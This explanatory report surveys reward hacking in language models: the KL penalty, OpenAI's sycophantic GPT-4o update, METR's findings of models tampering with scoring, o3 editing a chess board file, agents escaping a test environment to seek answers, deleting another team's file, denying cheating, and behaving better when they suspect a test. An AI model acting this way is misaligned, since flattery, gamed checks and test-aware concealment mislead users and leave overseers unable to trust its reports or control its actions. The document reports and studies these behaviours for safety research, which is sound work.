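Different experiments support calling the KL anchor a safeguard, a brake or a drawback. The GSM8K results suggest that the quality of the reward explains much of the disagreement. That comparison used the same policies, problems and training method throughout, and changed only how answers were checked. For the larger policy, removing the KL penalty had almost no effect when a rule checked the answers, but reduced accuracy from 55.5% to 1.9% when a language model judged them. Even if the anchor holds back training on rule-based rewards, removing it may therefore be unsafe when a language model gives the scores.

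Even if a KL penalty only slows the policy's drift, it can still be useful because it can keep that drift from continuing indefinitely. Early stopping gave the same gold reward as the penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but a developer without a gold reward does not know when to stop. Choosing the penalty's strength, β, is difficult for much the same reason. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method, so their results show what a well-tuned penalty can do rather than what a developer would get by guessing.

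Whether the KL anchor helps or hurts depends partly on the starting policy. Staying close to that policy helps if it exploits the reward less than the trained policy would, but preserves its exploits if training would have removed them. A developer could check which is happening by running a short trial without the penalty and having people review a sample of accepted answers from before and after the trial.

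## Reward exploitation observed in frontier language models

Developers and outside testers have also found reward exploitation in finished language models that nobody had deliberately set up to show it. The best-documented case involving human approval is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Most other reports are about agents that cheated on tasks checked by a program.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

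On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how training contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

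A small change in weights can be enough to make the combined reward favor flattery over candor. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid reply gets 0.88 and the flattering one 0.74. If it has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.76, even though user ratings still have less than half the weight.

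OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. The company tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later wrote that this was a mistake.

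The episode differs from the collapse in the gold-model experiments because many users approved of the replies. The ratings may have measured approval quite accurately, but people approved of something the designers did not want, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

OpenAI wrote that the ratings had probably amplified the change, but it did not report training a version without them, so the size of their effect is uncertain. To fix the problem, the company edited the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) and then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when users' ratings are good.

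### Tampering with the scoring of software tasks

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models had tampered with the scoring of programming and research tasks. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes one of these tasks, in which the model had to speed up a script that fine-tunes a neural network while keeping the resulting weights nearly the same. The scoring program timed the script and compared its weights with a baseline, so a model could copy the baseline weights and skip the training. METR reported cheating in almost 100% of attempts. This was the most exploitable task, so its rate is a poor guide to how often models cheat on ordinary work.

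A year later, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one method of cheating, in which the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. DeepSeek had also hidden its tests from R1-Zero, but hiding tests protects much less when a model can submit code, see the result and try again.

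METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Counting successful cheating as success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as failure may understate it, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR did not consider any of the estimates reliable.

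Other testers have found cheating in models from several companies. The UK's AI Security Institute gave cybersecurity tasks to five frontier models, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). NIST, the US standards agency, describes models that looked up benchmark answers online. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents reading a project's version history to see later changes to its code.

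NIST describes research by Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic that used impossible versions of common benchmarks. A model cannot pass such a test honestly, so researchers can count every pass as cheating without judging the model's intentions. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

In most of these tests, a finished model gains nothing from a high score, because its weights no longer change. Its cheating may be a habit that training rewarded, or the model may be taking its instructions too literally, and the score doesn't show which.

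### Chess with access to the game's files

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behavior, asked language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, which they were not good enough to do by playing normally. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and won no games fairly. In one case, o3 edited the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

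AlphaZero could make only legal moves, so it had to win by playing better chess. Palisade's models could also change files, so they could reach a winning position without playing the moves that lead to it. Neither experiment needed a learned reward or a misleading score. Under the rules of chess, the position on the board still showed correctly who was winning, but not how the pieces had got there.

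Palisade tested finished models, but training a model in a similar setup could teach it to cheat. Suppose a model beats the engine fairly once in 10,000 games. It also tries to alter the board once in 1,000 games, and this works half the time. On average, five of its first six wins would come from altering the board, and reinforcement learning would make that behavior more common long before the model had learned to play well.

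An easy way to stop a model from tampering with a chess board is to keep the board in a separate program that accepts only legal moves. A programming agent is harder to restrict because it must edit files and run commands to be useful, and some of those files may determine its score.

The study is weaker evidence about the models' motives. The models were told to win, so one could argue that they were following instructions. Palisade also chose an opponent they could not beat fairly, so the cheating rates may be much higher than on a task the models can do. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review of recent evidence, Rogero (2026) concludes that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or when an easier path is blocked.

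InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Krakovna and colleagues had warned about agents that could reach their own task specification.

### Wider misconduct after learning to cheat

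Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks may also misbehave in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in November 2025. Højmark and colleagues summarize that study and related research as showing that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those used in training. The models came to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. According to InternetUA, another Anthropic study in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

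One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, for example by stating that any way of passing the tests is fine in this exercise. A model that cheats is then following its instructions, so training no longer rewards it for doing something it has reason to think its developers oppose. Højmark and colleagues note that the method can still lead to unwanted behavior in other situations. The method also leaves the faulty checker in place, so training continues to reward cheating.

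### Changing what a model believes about its grader

It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a model is trying to satisfy its users or its grader, because a good grader usually rewards what users want. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried to tell the two aims apart by changing what a model believed. Højmark and colleagues call behavior reward-seeking if it depends on what a model thinks the grader rewards.

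They made two copies of the same model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate an example. If R is how often a copy uses the style, then

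grader gap = R(grader wants it, users do not) − R(users want it, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried documents about one party at a time, but this failed because models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

They applied the method to several versions of o3 saved during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favor tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was therefore specific to the grader rather than part of a general tendency to follow whatever the documents described.

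Another test measured honesty. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | 40% | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the earlier version's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the later version's odds by about 68. However, the later version had already been breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Compared with that baseline, the belief that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, while the other belief did not make it less honest.

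The researchers checked the method on models trained to please a known party, and on short Python tasks it identified the correct party every time. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

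The results measure how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs, not how often it mentions the grader. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

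These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and OpenAI never released them. The experiment is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning on capabilities can make a model more reward-seeking, but it does not measure how reward-seeking the released o3 was. It also covers mostly coding tasks from a single training run.

### Lower cheating rates in late 2026

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less often in at least one independent test. This test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, and it measures reward hacking on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

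In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
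|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Rates vary widely among Google's models, however, so a model's developer does not reliably predict its rate. OpenAI's low rates contrast with METR's finding of record cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol only five months earlier. But METR and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions, so comparing their results does not show how much OpenAI's models improved.

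A low average can also hide a problem in one kind of task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%. The rate counts only cheating that testers detect, and Rogero's review suggests that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways.

### Better aims or better guesses

Suppose one model cheats in 1% of its runs whether or not anyone is checking. Another cheats whenever it thinks nobody will check, but it recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in them. Both would score 1% on a test like Gray Swan's. In unsupervised work, the first would still cheat 1% of the time, while the second might cheat almost every time it had the chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that training against misbehavior may make the second kind of model better at guessing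 when it is being checked, without changing what it is trying to do.

Some models change their behavior when they think they are being tested. When the researchers stated the grader's and the user's conflicting preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which should stop models from learning the answers in training, but a model may still recognize an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

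A model's stated reasoning does not reliably settle the question either. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or may have recognized them without saying so. METR was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. By the same reasoning, a drop in visible cheating is reassuring only if testers could still detect hidden cheating.

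The low rates are still useful evidence, because a model that cheats in half its runs is unreliable whatever its aims, and one that behaves well whenever it suspects a check will behave well in much supervised work. Developers may also have removed much of the cheating by repairing the checkers that rewarded it. The belief-changing method could help distinguish these explanations, but Højmark and colleagues applied it to older models, so we don't know what results it would give for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

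### What outside testers cannot see

Outside testers can measure how often a finished model cheats, but they usually cannot trace the cheating to a particular reward. They do not see which answers earned rewards in training, how strong the KL penalty was, or whether the developers fixed a faulty checker partway through.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function used in scoring. DeepSeek's R1-Zero cheated more than DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same pretrained network, which suggests that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning encouraged cheating. But V3 had also been trained to imitate example answers, and R1-Zero had not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

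Developers can examine a model's internal activity during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder, and that this distinction grew over training. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward. This is evidence that the model was using what it had learned about the grader, and it is much stronger evidence than a cheating rate.

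When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the finished model's raw reasoning and to a version that OpenAI called "railfree". OpenAI also answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Even this unusually close access to a finished model would not show which rewards had led it to cheat. Similarly, anyone using ChatGPT in April 2025 could have noticed the flattery, but the public learned about the thumbs-up signal only because OpenAI disclosed it.
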